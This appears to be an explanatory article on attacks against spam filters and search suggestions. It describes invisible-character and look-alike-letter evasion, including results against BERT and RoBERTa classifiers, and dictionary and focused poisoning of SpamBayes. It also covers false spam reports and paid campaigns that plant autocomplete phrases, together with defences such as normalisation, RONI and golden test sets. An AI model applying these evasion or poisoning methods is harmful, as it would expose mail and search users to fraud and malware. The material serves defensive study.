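In a filter that adds up word weights, the effect of breaking a word depends on how the filter scores the broken version. Suppose a filter blocks any message scoring above 0, and an email scores +6, of which "funding", "loan" and "credit" contribute +5. If the filter ignores words that weren't in its training data, breaking all three lowers the score to +1, and the filter still blocks the email. Breaking words removes evidence of spam but, unlike padding, doesn't add evidence that the message is legitimate. Once the filter retrains on such emails, the broken words may also become strong signs of spam, because they rarely occur anywhere else.

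Neural filters usually use a program called a tokeniser to divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "funding" may be a single token that appeared often in the spam used to train the model. With the invisible character inside it, the word may be split into "fun", a rare token for the character, and "ding". *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, explains that characters missing from a model's vocabulary turn into an "unknown" token or cause the word to be split into the wrong pieces. The model may still recognise the message from its other words, so its accuracy can fall without collapsing. Some tokenisers delete invisible characters first, which makes the trick ineffective.

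### Older versions of the trick

Attackers had been breaking up words for years. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 invisible characters, including the zero-width space, that can disrupt text classifiers. It also reports that in late 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing emails with zero-width characters inside their malicious links. The emails got past Microsoft's protection for Office 365.

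Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) reported a steady increase in soft hyphens between the letters of words in phishing emails. It also described attackers who broke up words with extra letters at font size zero. The soft hyphens had a small drawback for the attacker, because they became visible if the reader narrowed the window enough to break a word across two lines.

Another old method replaces letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs), such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection* (Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon, 2020) showed that this could get messages past the spam filters of the time. Deleting invisible characters restores the original word, but look-alikes are harder to repair because deleting them leaves gaps.

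The 2026 campaign differed from these mainly in its scale and its choice of character. Microsoft warns that filters built to remove zero-width spaces may miss tag characters, because attackers have used them less often.

### Tests on text message filters

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured how such changes affect text-message filters. They sent the messages from a newly registered SIM card, so the phone apps they tested had no sender history and had to judge the text. They also ran filters based on language models directly. The table shows the share of spam each filter detected in a set of 300 spam messages and in altered copies of them.

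| Filter | Unaltered | Visible space inside words | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| BERT, trained by the researchers | 99.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| A public RoBERTa model | 99.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

An ordinary space inside a word weakened the three apps' filtering almost as much as an invisible character did. Against filters like these, the invisible character's main advantage is that the recipient sees nothing odd.

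The two language models reacted very differently, plausibly because of their tokenisers. BERT's standard tokeniser deletes most invisible formatting characters before it divides the text, while RoBERTa's keeps them. Deleting these characters does not help against look-alike letters, which defeated both models. The 300 messages were unusually easy for the RoBERTa model, which caught only 68% of the spam in the full test set, so the drop shown in the table is more informative than its starting figure.

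Salman and colleagues also tested whether the altered messages would survive delivery by sending ten of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone. The invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, but characters that reverse the direction of the text did not. The test used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may treat such characters differently.

### Normalising the text

Microsoft's main advice is to normalise the text before analysing it, so that "funding" with an invisible character inside becomes "funding" again. The filter works on a copy, so the recipient's message doesn't change.

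Unicode's standard normalisation forms leave tag characters in place and do not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one. *Data interference* (2025) explains that these forms deal with different ways of encoding equivalent characters, such as "é", which a computer can store as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. A filter therefore has to remove invisible characters in a separate step. For look-alikes, it can use the Unicode Consortium's database of easily confused characters, which *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) describes.

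4n6 Beat's *Phishing subjects with invisible characters* relays a report of a phishing email whose sender had split the subject line into several encoded pieces and put soft hyphens between the letters. A filter that looks for soft hyphens before decoding the pieces won't find any, so it has to decode them first.

Converting every look-alike letter would turn a Russian email into nonsense, so it is safer to convert letters only in words that mix alphabets. Even these words can be harmless. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023), which describes a detector for look-alikes and invisible characters, notes that legitimate messages also contain decorative lettering and mixed scripts.

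The evidence that normalisation works is mostly indirect. ActiveCampaign's test supports it if the company's system normalises text, but the company was testing its own product. BERT's small loss in the table is better evidence, because its tokeniser deletes invisible characters, which in effect normalises the text. Salman and colleagues list normalisation by phone networks as future work.

After retraining on examples of every trick, BERT detected 99.5% of the messages with look-alike letters. When the examples included only inserted letters and invisible characters, it detected 79.7% of those messages. Retraining therefore helped much less against a kind of change missing from the examples. The 99.5% may be too high, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the examples came from the training messages or the test messages.

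### Reading the message as an image

Microsoft says its email filter, Defender for Office 365, can also take a picture of a message and read the text from it using optical character recognition. An invisible character leaves no mark in the picture, so the software reads "funding". It should usually read a look-alike character as the letter it resembles. The method also excludes text the sender has hidden from the recipient, such as the newsletters and novels used as padding.

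A sender could add visual noise, as spammers once did to image spam, though noise strong enough to confuse the software may also put off the reader. Making and reading a picture of every message takes more computing than analysing its text. The picture can also differ from what the recipient sees, because emails look different on different screens.

### A rare character as a warning sign

The first version of Microsoft's rule matched any message that contained a tag character, so it kept catching harmless emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales. Each of these emojis consists of a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell a code for the country, such as "gbwls" for Wales. The researchers changed the rule to ignore these emojis. Most of the remaining matches were also harmless, and came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding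 or testing messages.

The loan campaign was easy to see against such a low background. About 96% of the messages the rule flagged fitted the campaign's pattern. Microsoft now calls the characters a high-confidence warning sign, but their reliability depends on how heavily attackers are using them. Before 9 February, the same rule had found mostly harmless mail.

The sender faced a trade-off in choosing a character. Filters are more likely to remove a zero-width space than a tag character during normalisation, because attackers have used zero-width spaces for years, but a tag character is more likely to look suspicious. A filter should record that the character was present before deleting it, so that it can clean the text and still treat the character as a warning sign.

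### Did the trick work?

The campaign's volume shows only that the sender used the trick, not whether it worked. Microsoft says that more than 99% of the messages were flagged by protections that did not depend on detecting the characters, such as sender and link reputation, authentication checks, and classifiers trained to recognise spam and phishing. TNW's conclusion that "the evasion failed" goes further than the evidence.

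The figure comes from Microsoft, which sells Defender, and covers only messages that Defender examined. Companies with simpler filters may have fared worse. On the peak day, 1% of the messages would have been about 23,700, so missing even a small share could have mattered, although the rule for tag characters may have caught some of them.

Microsoft also doesn't report how each protection performed. The invisible characters might have fooled many of the text classifiers while the checks on senders and links caught the same emails. To measure the characters' effect, Microsoft would have to compare how often it detects the same emails with and without them. The sender may have stopped using them because they never worked, or because they worked only until filters adapted.

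The figure is better evidence for layered filtering, which combines several kinds of check. A character hidden in a word may confuse several text models at once, but it does not change the domain's history or a link's destination. The apps that Salman and colleagues tested had only the text to check and missed more than half of the spam with invisible characters. This contrast suggests that the other checks matter a great deal, though the two sources studied different filters, characters and kinds of message.

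Adding checks can also flag more legitimate mail, an effect Salman and colleagues measured by combining text filters. When they flagged every message that at least one of seven public models classified as spam, they caught 99.7% of the spam with invisible characters but also flagged 13.9% of legitimate messages. If 5% of all messages were spam, nearly three in four of the flagged messages would be legitimate. A combination of three models, one of them retrained on altered spam, caught 98.7% of the altered spam and wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages. Requiring at least two of those three models to classify a message as spam reduced the share of altered spam caught to 78.9%. Microsoft does not report how much legitimate mail the protections behind its 99% figure flag.

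## Corrupting the examples a spam filter learns from

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested two poisoning attacks on SpamBayes. In both, the attacker sends emails that make the filter block legitimate mail once it has learned from them.

A spammer can gain from this because people who keep finding real messages in the spam folder will either search through it and see the advertisements, or turn the filter off. An attacker might also want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

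The researchers imagined an organisation that runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week, on all the email they receive. The attacker controls little beyond the body of each email, and the filter always learns the attacker's emails as spam. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the emails really are spam.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes counts how many messages of each kind contain a token. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the token w. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives the raw score as

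P_R(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

A token that occurs only in ham scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1.

Suppose the training mail has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 100 ham messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 emails containing the word, which the filter learns as spam. The training mail now has 5,101 spam messages, and the word's score rises to (5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 100), or about 0.50. If the word had occurred in only 10 ham messages, its score would be about 0.91.

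| Ham messages containing the word | Raw score before the attack | Raw score after 101 attack emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

The spam scores of rare words change most because the filter has seen few legitimate messages that contain them. In a person's mail, these are often clients' surnames or project names. An attacker who knows these words can turn them into signs of spam, although Paul Graham expected them to protect personal filters.

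SpamBayes adjusts the raw score so that one or two messages don't decide it. With N(w) as the number of training messages that contain the token, the adjusted score is

P_S(w) = [s × b + N(w) × P_R(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here b is the score of a token the filter has never seen, and s sets how strongly the formula pulls other scores towards b. With b at 0.5 and s at 1, the score of the word from 10 ham messages starts at 0.05 instead of 0 and ends at 0.90 instead of 0.91, so the adjustment offers little protection against 101 emails.

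### From word scores to a verdict

SpamBayes classifies a new message using at most 150 tokens. It chooses those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. In the example, the word that rose to 0.50 no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate, and the word that rose to 0.90 counts as evidence of spam.

The filter combines the scores by Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools several independent pieces of evidence. For n tokens, it computes

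H = 1 − F(−2 Σ log P_S(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ log [1 − P_S(w)])

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. High token scores push H towards 1 and S towards 0, so the message score I approaches 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything between is "unsure".

A short email with only two informative words, each previously found in 10 ham messages, scores about 0.01 before the attack, so the filter accepts it. If the attacker's 101 emails contain both words, the score rises to about 0.97 and the filter marks the email as spam. If they contain only one of the words, the score is about 0.43 and the filter labels the email unsure.

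### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can try to raise the score of every word the victim might receive. The score of one token doesn't depend on which other tokens an attack email contains, so adding words makes the email longer without weakening the effect of the others. The ideal attack email would contain every possible token. Nelson and colleagues approximated it with an English dictionary and with a list of the most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

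The mail came from the TREC 2005 collection, which has 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages and is based on emails from Enron. In the main experiment, the filter learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus the attack emails. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the experiment and added a shorter word list. The table gives his results for 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training mail. The totals appear to include ham that the filter marked as unsure.

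| Words in each attack email | Share of ham misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every token (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common Usenet words | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common Usenet words | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The original paper reported that the longer Usenet list made the filter mishandle 36% of real mail, and described the filter as unusable at that point. The researchers did not test that judgement on users, but few people would rely on a filter that mishandles so much of their real mail.

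The Usenet list did twice as much damage as the dictionary, even though it was shorter. About 26,600 of its words occurred in the TREC emails, compared with 16,100 from the dictionary, because people write slang and misspellings that dictionaries omit.

The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. According to Nelson and colleagues, 204 dictionary emails contained seven times as many tokens as all the original mail, so the 101 emails in the table would contain about three and a half times as many. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages had more than 5,000 tokens, so a filter could refuse to learn from anything longer. Nelson points out that the attacker could respond by splitting the dictionary among several emails. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, each copy of the dictionary would need 20 emails, and 101 copies would need 2,020. The limit wouldn't stop the attack, but the attacker would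 have to supply about 17% of the training mail instead of 1%, which would be much easier to notice.

There is little evidence that spammers used dictionary attacks. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared the attack to one described in a 2004 technical report and said he had not seen spammers try it since. Nelson's thesis reproduces four real emails that resemble dictionary attacks. None contains an advertisement, and most contain many rare words. They may have been attacks, but a spammer could also have sent them by mistake or to test a filter.

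### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one expected message needs only the words likely to appear in it. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to keep a customer from seeing rival bids by sending the customer junk mail containing the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. When the filter retrains, it learns to treat those names as signs of spam and may send the real bids to the spam folder. The attack emails can be as short as ordinary messages, and the attacker can include unrelated words to disguise their purpose.

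In the dictionary attack, the words that are easiest to corrupt are also the least likely to appear in the next message. An attacker who knows what that message will say avoids this problem.

The attack works even if the attacker misses some of the words. The spam scores of the missed words fall slightly, because the total number of spam messages in the training mail grows while the number containing those words stays the same. In the earlier example, the score of a word found in 100 ham and 100 spam messages would fall only from 0.500 to 0.495.

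Nelson and colleagues reported that a well-informed attacker could remove the target email from the inbox 90% of the time. In the thesis's experiment, the attacker knew half the tokens in the target and sent 101 emails, which joined 10,000 others in the training mail. The filter then marked the target as spam or unsure in over 90% of trials. The trials used 20 target emails in each of ten rounds, and every target had more than 100 tokens.

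The 2008 paper reported a much weaker result for a similar test. With 100 attack emails in a mailbox of 5,000 and a 50% chance of guessing each token, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson says the later test differed by fixing the share of known tokens at exactly half and leaving out short messages. These changes seem too small to explain the whole difference, so the 90% figure is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would.

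### Rejecting messages that harm the filter

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message before the filter learns from it. In their method, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the defender trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect one. With so few training messages, the effect of a single one is visible. Both filters then classify 50 other messages whose labels are known. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the suspect message if it causes too many extra mistakes.

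Every type of dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those figures flagged all the dictionary emails and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The test was small, and an attacker who split the dictionary among many emails might keep the damage from each one below the cutoff.

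RONI failed against the focused attack. An email full of a rival company's product names doesn't make the filter misclassify the 50 test messages if none of them mentions those products, so the harm appears only when the bid arrives.

The method also needs mail that the defender knows to be clean. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* that this makes it impractical when the attack emails were already in the filter's first training set, because the defender would have to try an enormous number of ways of dividing that set into clean and poisoned messages.

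### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If a typical ham message moves from 0.1 to 0.6 while spam stays near 0.97, a threshold of 0.8 still separates them. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried choosing new thresholds at each retraining. They trained a filter on half of the mail, scored the other half, and chose the thresholds that best separated ham from spam.

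The filter no longer marked any ham as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the mail. Users would get their real messages back but have to sort the spam by hand, which may be all a spammer wants.

### Separating the attack from ordinary spam

Miller and colleagues argue that naive Bayes is easy to poison because it describes all spam with a single set of word frequencies, so the attack emails blend into it. Their defence allows for two kinds of spam, each with its own word frequencies. The probability of a message x, given that its label is spam, becomes

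P(x | spam) = β₁ P(x | group 1) + β₂ P(x | group 2)

where β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the two groups and add up to 1. The program starts group 2 with word frequencies resembling ham. It then estimates how likely each spam-labelled message is to belong to each group, recalculates the word frequencies from those estimates, and repeats the two steps until they settle. A statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary complexity decides whether the mail needs two groups at all. If it does, the program discards the group whose messages look like ham.

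Miller and colleagues also used TREC 2005 mail, with 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages for training. Each of their attack emails was as long as a normal spam message and contained words drawn at random according to their frequency in ham. When more than 20,000 attack emails arrived during retraining, the ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly, while the two-group filter's stayed at about 90%.

At that point, the attack emails outnumbered the real spam by more than two to one. This is hard to compare directly with Nelson's 1%, because each of his emails contained a whole dictionary and the filters worked differently. When Miller and colleagues put the attack in the first training set, their method again did much better than ordinary naive Bayes against large attacks, but about the same against small ones.

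The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who corrupts both the spam and the legitimate email would be harder to stop, and that ordinary changes in spam over time could be confused with an attack. They tested only attacks on the filter as a whole, and a few emails aimed at one expected message might not form a recognisable group. The method might also discard real spam that a sender has padded with innocent words, and a filter needs those examples to learn to catch padding.

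### False reports that spam is legitimate

The Berkeley attacks rely on the filter learning the attacker's mail as spam. An attacker who can get mail labelled as ham can instead train the filter to let later spam through. Nelson tested this with emails that combined text from legitimate messages with the headers of a spam campaign. When the filter learned them as ham, it began to treat the headers as evidence of legitimate mail, and almost 90% of the campaign's later spam reached the user. The attacker had to supply just under 10% of the training mail. Nelson considered this attack less plausible than the others, because users would have to accept the emails as legitimate.

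On a webmail service, however, spammers can also be users. Most services let anyone with an account report that a message in the spam folder is legitimate. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), Microsoft described a lawsuit alleging that a group of spammers had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of the main defendant had cited the messages marked this way as proof that the mail was not spam. Microsoft's claims were allegations, not court findings.

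Spammers also used hijacked accounts to vote that spam was legitimate, which let the internet addresses that sent it keep operating for longer. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found this in *Spam or ham?*, using four months of reports at a large webmail provider. Their method, which looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

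Google has described similar attempts against Gmail. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge quantities of spam as legitimate, and that there were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account shows that attackers thought the method was worth trying on a filter far more complex than SpamBayes. He does not say how many reports each attempt involved or whether any of them changed what Gmail let through.

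### False complaints against legitimate senders

People can also do the opposite and misuse the "report spam" button to get a legitimate sender blocked. The result resembles that of the focused attack, but the attacker doesn't have to write any emails or guess any words. They only have to receive the sender's messages, for example by signing up many accounts for a competitor's newsletter, and report them as spam.

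Bursztein says attackers use false feedback to hurt competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks. His examples are thousands of one-star ratings that users of the forum 4chan left for CNN's app, and a black-market post about using Google to remove a competitor. He expects attackers to abuse any feedback system, but neither example is a documented campaign of false spam complaints.

Honest mistakes make false complaints harder to detect. *Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012), a set of slides about Google's work against abuse, says that people report messages that aren't spam and that attackers frequently game reporting systems. At the time, Gmail's abuse address received more than 40 reports a second. Hearn considered individual reports too uneven to be useful except in large numbers. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* tells users not to worry about a single mistaken report, since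 most providers look for several.

Requiring several reports protects senders from mistakes, but an attacker with enough accounts can still file that many. Bursztein therefore advises services never to let reports trigger a penalty directly, but to check first whether they are genuine and combine them with other evidence. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback arranged it, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get those people punished.

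### Limiting what reports can change

Bursztein recommends limiting the share of training data that can come from any small group of users or internet addresses. A service can cap the number of reports it accepts from each user, or give less weight to each additional one. If a user's second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 100 reports count as much as about five at full weight.

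An attacker can get round limits on reports, like limits on test messages, by using more accounts. If a service accepted ten reports from each account, a spammer would need 100,000 accounts to submit a million. According to Hearn, phone-verified Gmail accounts sold for $120 to $150 per thousand in 2012, so 100,000 of them would have cost $12,000 to $15,000. Hearn thought these prices made sending bulk spam from Gmail accounts unprofitable, but a spammer might pay that much to weaken the filter for a much larger campaign. The limits work better if the service can also recognise accounts that act together, as Ramachandran and colleagues tried to do.

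Before releasing a retrained filter, a service can compare it with the previous one. Bursztein suggests running both on the same mail but using only the old one's decisions, trying the new one on a fraction of the traffic, or testing it on past mail. If the new filter accepts a type of message that the old one blocked, staff can look for the reports that caused the change. A large difference doesn't prove an attack, since a filter should also change when spam changes.

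This comparison is less useful against an attacker who works slowly. Nelson tested gradual poisoning on a system that detects unusual network traffic, increasing the amount of false data by 1% to 15% each week. Faster increases made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. A spam filter could have the same weakness if the service compares it only with last week's version. Comparing it with a much older version as well should help, though ordinary changes in mail would then account for more of the difference.

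A fixed test set provides a reference that attackers cannot change through their reports. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset, a collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify accurately before release. It can reveal gradual damage that week-to-week comparisons miss, if the damage affects the kinds of message in the set. Like RONI, it would probably miss a focused attack, because it is unlikely to include bids from the company the attacker wants to block. Staff also have to update the set as spam changes, without adding unverified user reports.

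### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The SpamBayes experiments and Google's account of Gmail are old, and recent research on poisoned spam filters seems to consist mainly of laboratory tests. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes an attack on a small text-message filter trained on 979 messages and using only 48 words. The attacker deleted or duplicated training messages to change what the filter learned about a chosen word. For the word "send", this took ten changes, or about 1% of the training set. That share is similar to the one in the 2008 experiments, but this attacker must be able to alter the stored training data, which is much harder than sending an email.

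*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) includes tests on Spambase, a standard collection that represents 4,601 emails as rows of numbers. The attack adds rows and may use values that no real email could produce. The paper therefore presents the attack's strength as an upper limit on what a real sender could achieve.

Neither study tests a working mail service or reports an attack on one. Providers may have seen more attempts like those of 2017 and 2018 without disclosing them, since spammers could learn from a detailed account which of their false reports providers had noticed.

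## Planting phrases in search suggestions

A search engine bases its suggestions mainly on what people search for, so an attacker can plant a phrase by arranging enough searches for it to look popular. This is poisoning, like sending misleading mail to a spam filter, but the attacker doesn't have to write any messages.

### How an engine chooses suggestions

Besides counting common searches, Google adjusts its suggestions for place and time. In one of Google's examples, people who type "driving test" see different suggestions in California and Ontario. In another, after a basketball team wins a big game, searches about that game may appear even if searches about the team are more common overall. For a long query, Google may predict only the next few words, because few people have typed the full query before.

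Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) lists similar factors: popularity, trends, location, language and search history. Bing also uses text-generating software trained on past queries.

Both companies then filter the suggestions by content. Google doesn't allow predictions that support or oppose a politician, make dangerous health claims, or link a named person with disparaging terms. It may also block a prediction that is unlikely to lead to reliable pages, such as a rumour after a news event. These rules don't affect the search results, and people can still type the blocked query.

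Neither company publishes how much weight it gives each factor. According to *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026), search companies keep the exact mechanisms obscure.

### Making a phrase look popular

A simple search engine might rank completions by the number of searches in the past month and show the top ten. If the tenth completion of "flights" gets 200,000 searches a month, an attacker needs more than 200,000 to displace it. If the tenth completion of "online backup free download" gets 60, the attacker needs 61, or about two a day. Real engines also use other factors, which may help the attacker. A sudden rise in searches can look like a trend, and searches from one city may be enough to change the suggestions there.

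Thousands of searches from one computer would be easy to spot, so sellers of planted suggestions spread the searches across many computers. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, contacted sellers and studied their tools. Some sellers paid people in many places to search by hand. Another gave its customers software that searched for other customers' phrases. A Chinese service supplied code for websites that made each visitor's browser send searches in the background, and the researchers found this code on about 10,000 sites.

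The researchers also bought a campaign from an American company. Its workers searched Google for the researchers' phrase, clicked on the researchers' website and then followed another link there, as an interested customer might. The site received an average of 5.4 visits a day, from 102 different computers in all. Within a month, after about 160 visits, the phrase was at the top of the suggestions. The campaign promoted a single phrase, and the workers may have made searches that didn't lead to a recorded visit, but the result suggests that changing the suggestions for an uncommon search takes little effort.

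In January 2020 prosecutors in Seoul announced charges against four people over searches sent from 210,000 hacked computers in South Korean internet cafés to manipulate search suggestions. Lee reported in *210,000 PCs in Nationwide PC Bangs Hacked* that the group hid malicious functions in management software it supplied to 3,000 cafés. In a year it manipulated search terms 160 million times and got 45,000 phrases into autocomplete and 94,000 into lists of related searches, which is about 1,150 manipulations per phrase. The group earned 400 million won, or less than 3,000 won per phrase. The heads of the software company and a marketing company received suspended prison sentences, as Lee reported in *Gang Sentenced to Probation in First Trial for Implanting Malware*.

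Limiting how much one user or internet address can contribute does little against attacks spread this widely, as with false reports to email providers.

### Reaching users without changing the ranking

Ranking highly for a common search is hard because many established websites compete for the top results. Attackers can avoid this competition by planting a suggestion that changes what the user searches for.

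In the main example from Wang and colleagues, someone looking for backup software typed "online backup free download", and Google suggested "strongvault online backup free download". The name "strongvault" did not appear in the top 100 results for the original search. A page offering the program ranked highly for the suggested search, as expected when the search included its name. The attacker didn't need to change how Google ranked pages for either search. The program installed adware and hijacked the user's browser.

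People may also trust a suggestion because they assume many others have searched for it. Wang and colleagues found suggestions promoting payday lenders even though Google banned payday loan advertisements at the time. Lenders could still pay for searches to plant their names in the suggestions.

Some attackers also planted phrases in web pages. The researchers found 2,928 hacked websites containing these phrases, and thought the pages might help the phrases rise in the list of suggestions. This is plausible, since Google says some predictions draw on word patterns from across the web, but they did not test it.

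### How the detector worked

A search company can look for planted phrases in its search records, but outsiders can't see those records, so Wang and colleagues relied on coverage by reputable websites. Anyone can arrange thousands of searches for an obscure product, but getting many such sites to write about it is much harder.

Their program first compared the words in each suggestion with the words the user had typed. It represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. It treated a suggestion as suspicious if the suggestion added a very rare word or one with little connection to the others, because planted suggestions usually name a specific, little-known product. This step reduced 114 million suggestions to about 1 million without running any searches.

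For the suggestions that remained, the program compared the top 20 results for the original search with the top 20 for the full suggestion. If a suggestion is really popular, the two lists should have something in common. "Norton", a well-known brand, often appeared in the results for "online backup free download" even when the user had not typed it. The program measured the similarity of the two lists of websites with a formula called rank-biased overlap:

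RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A(d), for d = 1, 2, 3 …

Here A(d) is the share of websites that the first d results on each list have in common. The researchers set p to 0.9, which gives more weight to the top of the lists. If two lists of 20 share only one website, the score is about 0.25 when that website is first on both and 0.02 when it is tenth on both. Among the examples used to develop the program, legitimate suggestions averaged 0.33 and planted ones 0.08.

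The program combined this score with other evidence: whether the added words became more common in the titles of the results, how popular the websites were, and how many results the engine found.

The researchers trained the program on 300 suggestions they had checked and judged legitimate and 150 planted ones that promotion companies had posted online to advertise their services. In tests on these examples, its precision (the share of flagged suggestions that were planted) was 96.23%, and it found 95.63% of the planted ones. The researchers then checked 1,000 results from the large collection by hand and estimated its precision there at 95.4%.

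### How common planted suggestions were

The researchers collected suggestions every day from 9 February to 9 May 2017. The table shows the share that their program classified as manipulated, and how many of those were among the first three suggestions.

| Search engine | Suggestions judged manipulated | Share of these in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.48% | 16.6% |
| Bing | 0.37% | 14.2% |
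| Yahoo | 0.20% | 29.1% |

Google's figure is about one suggestion in 200, but the paper is inconsistent about the total number of manipulated suggestions, giving 460,000 in one place and 383,000 in another. It also names lending as the worst-affected subject, at 4.13%. This ranking is doubtful because the counts printed beside the percentages give rates of 4.0% to 4.6% for every subject.

Manipulated phrases stayed in Google's suggestions for an average of 34 days, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones, and 39.3% of the manipulated phrases lasted more than 30 days. Both averages are probably too low, because the researchers could not follow a phrase beyond their three months of data. The averages don't show how quickly Google reacted, since a phrase might disappear because the customer stopped paying for the manipulation.

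One of the American companies charged $370 a month, another charged $1,200 a month, and a third charged a flat $2,500. They said a phrase would take up to three months to appear. Two Chinese services charged between $1 and $20 a day.

Wang and colleagues estimated what a buyer could earn from the traffic. People searched for the average manipulated phrase 584 times a month, about 71.3% of searches led to a click, and advertisers paid an average of $0.23 per click. Multiplying these figures gives just over $95 a month, much less than the American companies charged. At those prices, a buyer would usually lose money unless each visitor was worth far more than an ordinary advertising click, as might be the case for a lender or a fraudster.

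Most of the flagged suggestions seem to have promoted obscure but ordinary businesses. The researchers linked at least 20% to what they call underground advertising, which includes gambling and malware. For 5.6%, the top 20 search results included a hacked or malicious website.

### What the method could miss

Wang and colleagues did not have the engines' search records, so they could not confirm that anyone had planted a particular suggestion. They counted a suggestion as manipulated if it resembled known examples, and they acknowledge that such cases are hard to verify. If a small company ran a successful television advertisement, real customers might search for its name, and the program could flag the resulting suggestion. Someone checking it by hand might make the same mistake, because they would also be looking for a little-known product that was missing from the original results. The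 95.4% precision therefore measures how often the program agreed with the researchers' judgement, which may sometimes have been wrong.

The program could also miss planted suggestions that didn't resemble its training examples. An attacker could promote a product that was already well known, or fill the top 20 results with suitable pages, though the researchers thought this would cost more and make the suggestion less attractive. Some campaigns instead try to hide a suggestion. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, some companies pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to push an unflattering suggestion down the list by searching for particular terms. If those terms are ordinary, such as a company's name followed by "careers", the program would be unlikely to flag them.

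The study covered mainly English suggestions, starting from popular searches on subjects such as finance and law, plus about 900 gambling and drug terms. It left out Chinese search engines, online shops and suggestions based on a person's own history. It also gave every suggestion equal weight, however many people saw it, so the 0.48% is not the chance that a suggestion a user saw was planted.

### Harmful suggestions that nobody planted

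A false or offensive suggestion can appear without an attacker. When people hear a rumour about someone, many search for it to check whether it is true. Their searches can turn the rumour into a suggestion, which spreads it to people who had not heard it.

In 2012 a Japanese court ordered Google to stop suggesting search terms that linked a man's name to crimes he had not committed. Out-Law News' *Google ordered to remove suggested search terms* reports that the man blamed the suggestions for the loss of his job. The report doesn't mention an organised campaign to plant the suggestions. To find out whether there had been one, Google would have had to examine who made the searches and when.

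Whether someone planted a disparaging suggestion may matter little to the person it names, and Google's rule against such suggestions applies either way. It matters more when the suggestion is an advertisement, such as the name of a backup program. The name breaks none of the rules on offensive or dangerous content, so a filter that checks only the wording will let it through. To catch it, the search engine has to detect something unusual about the searches or the websites they lead to.

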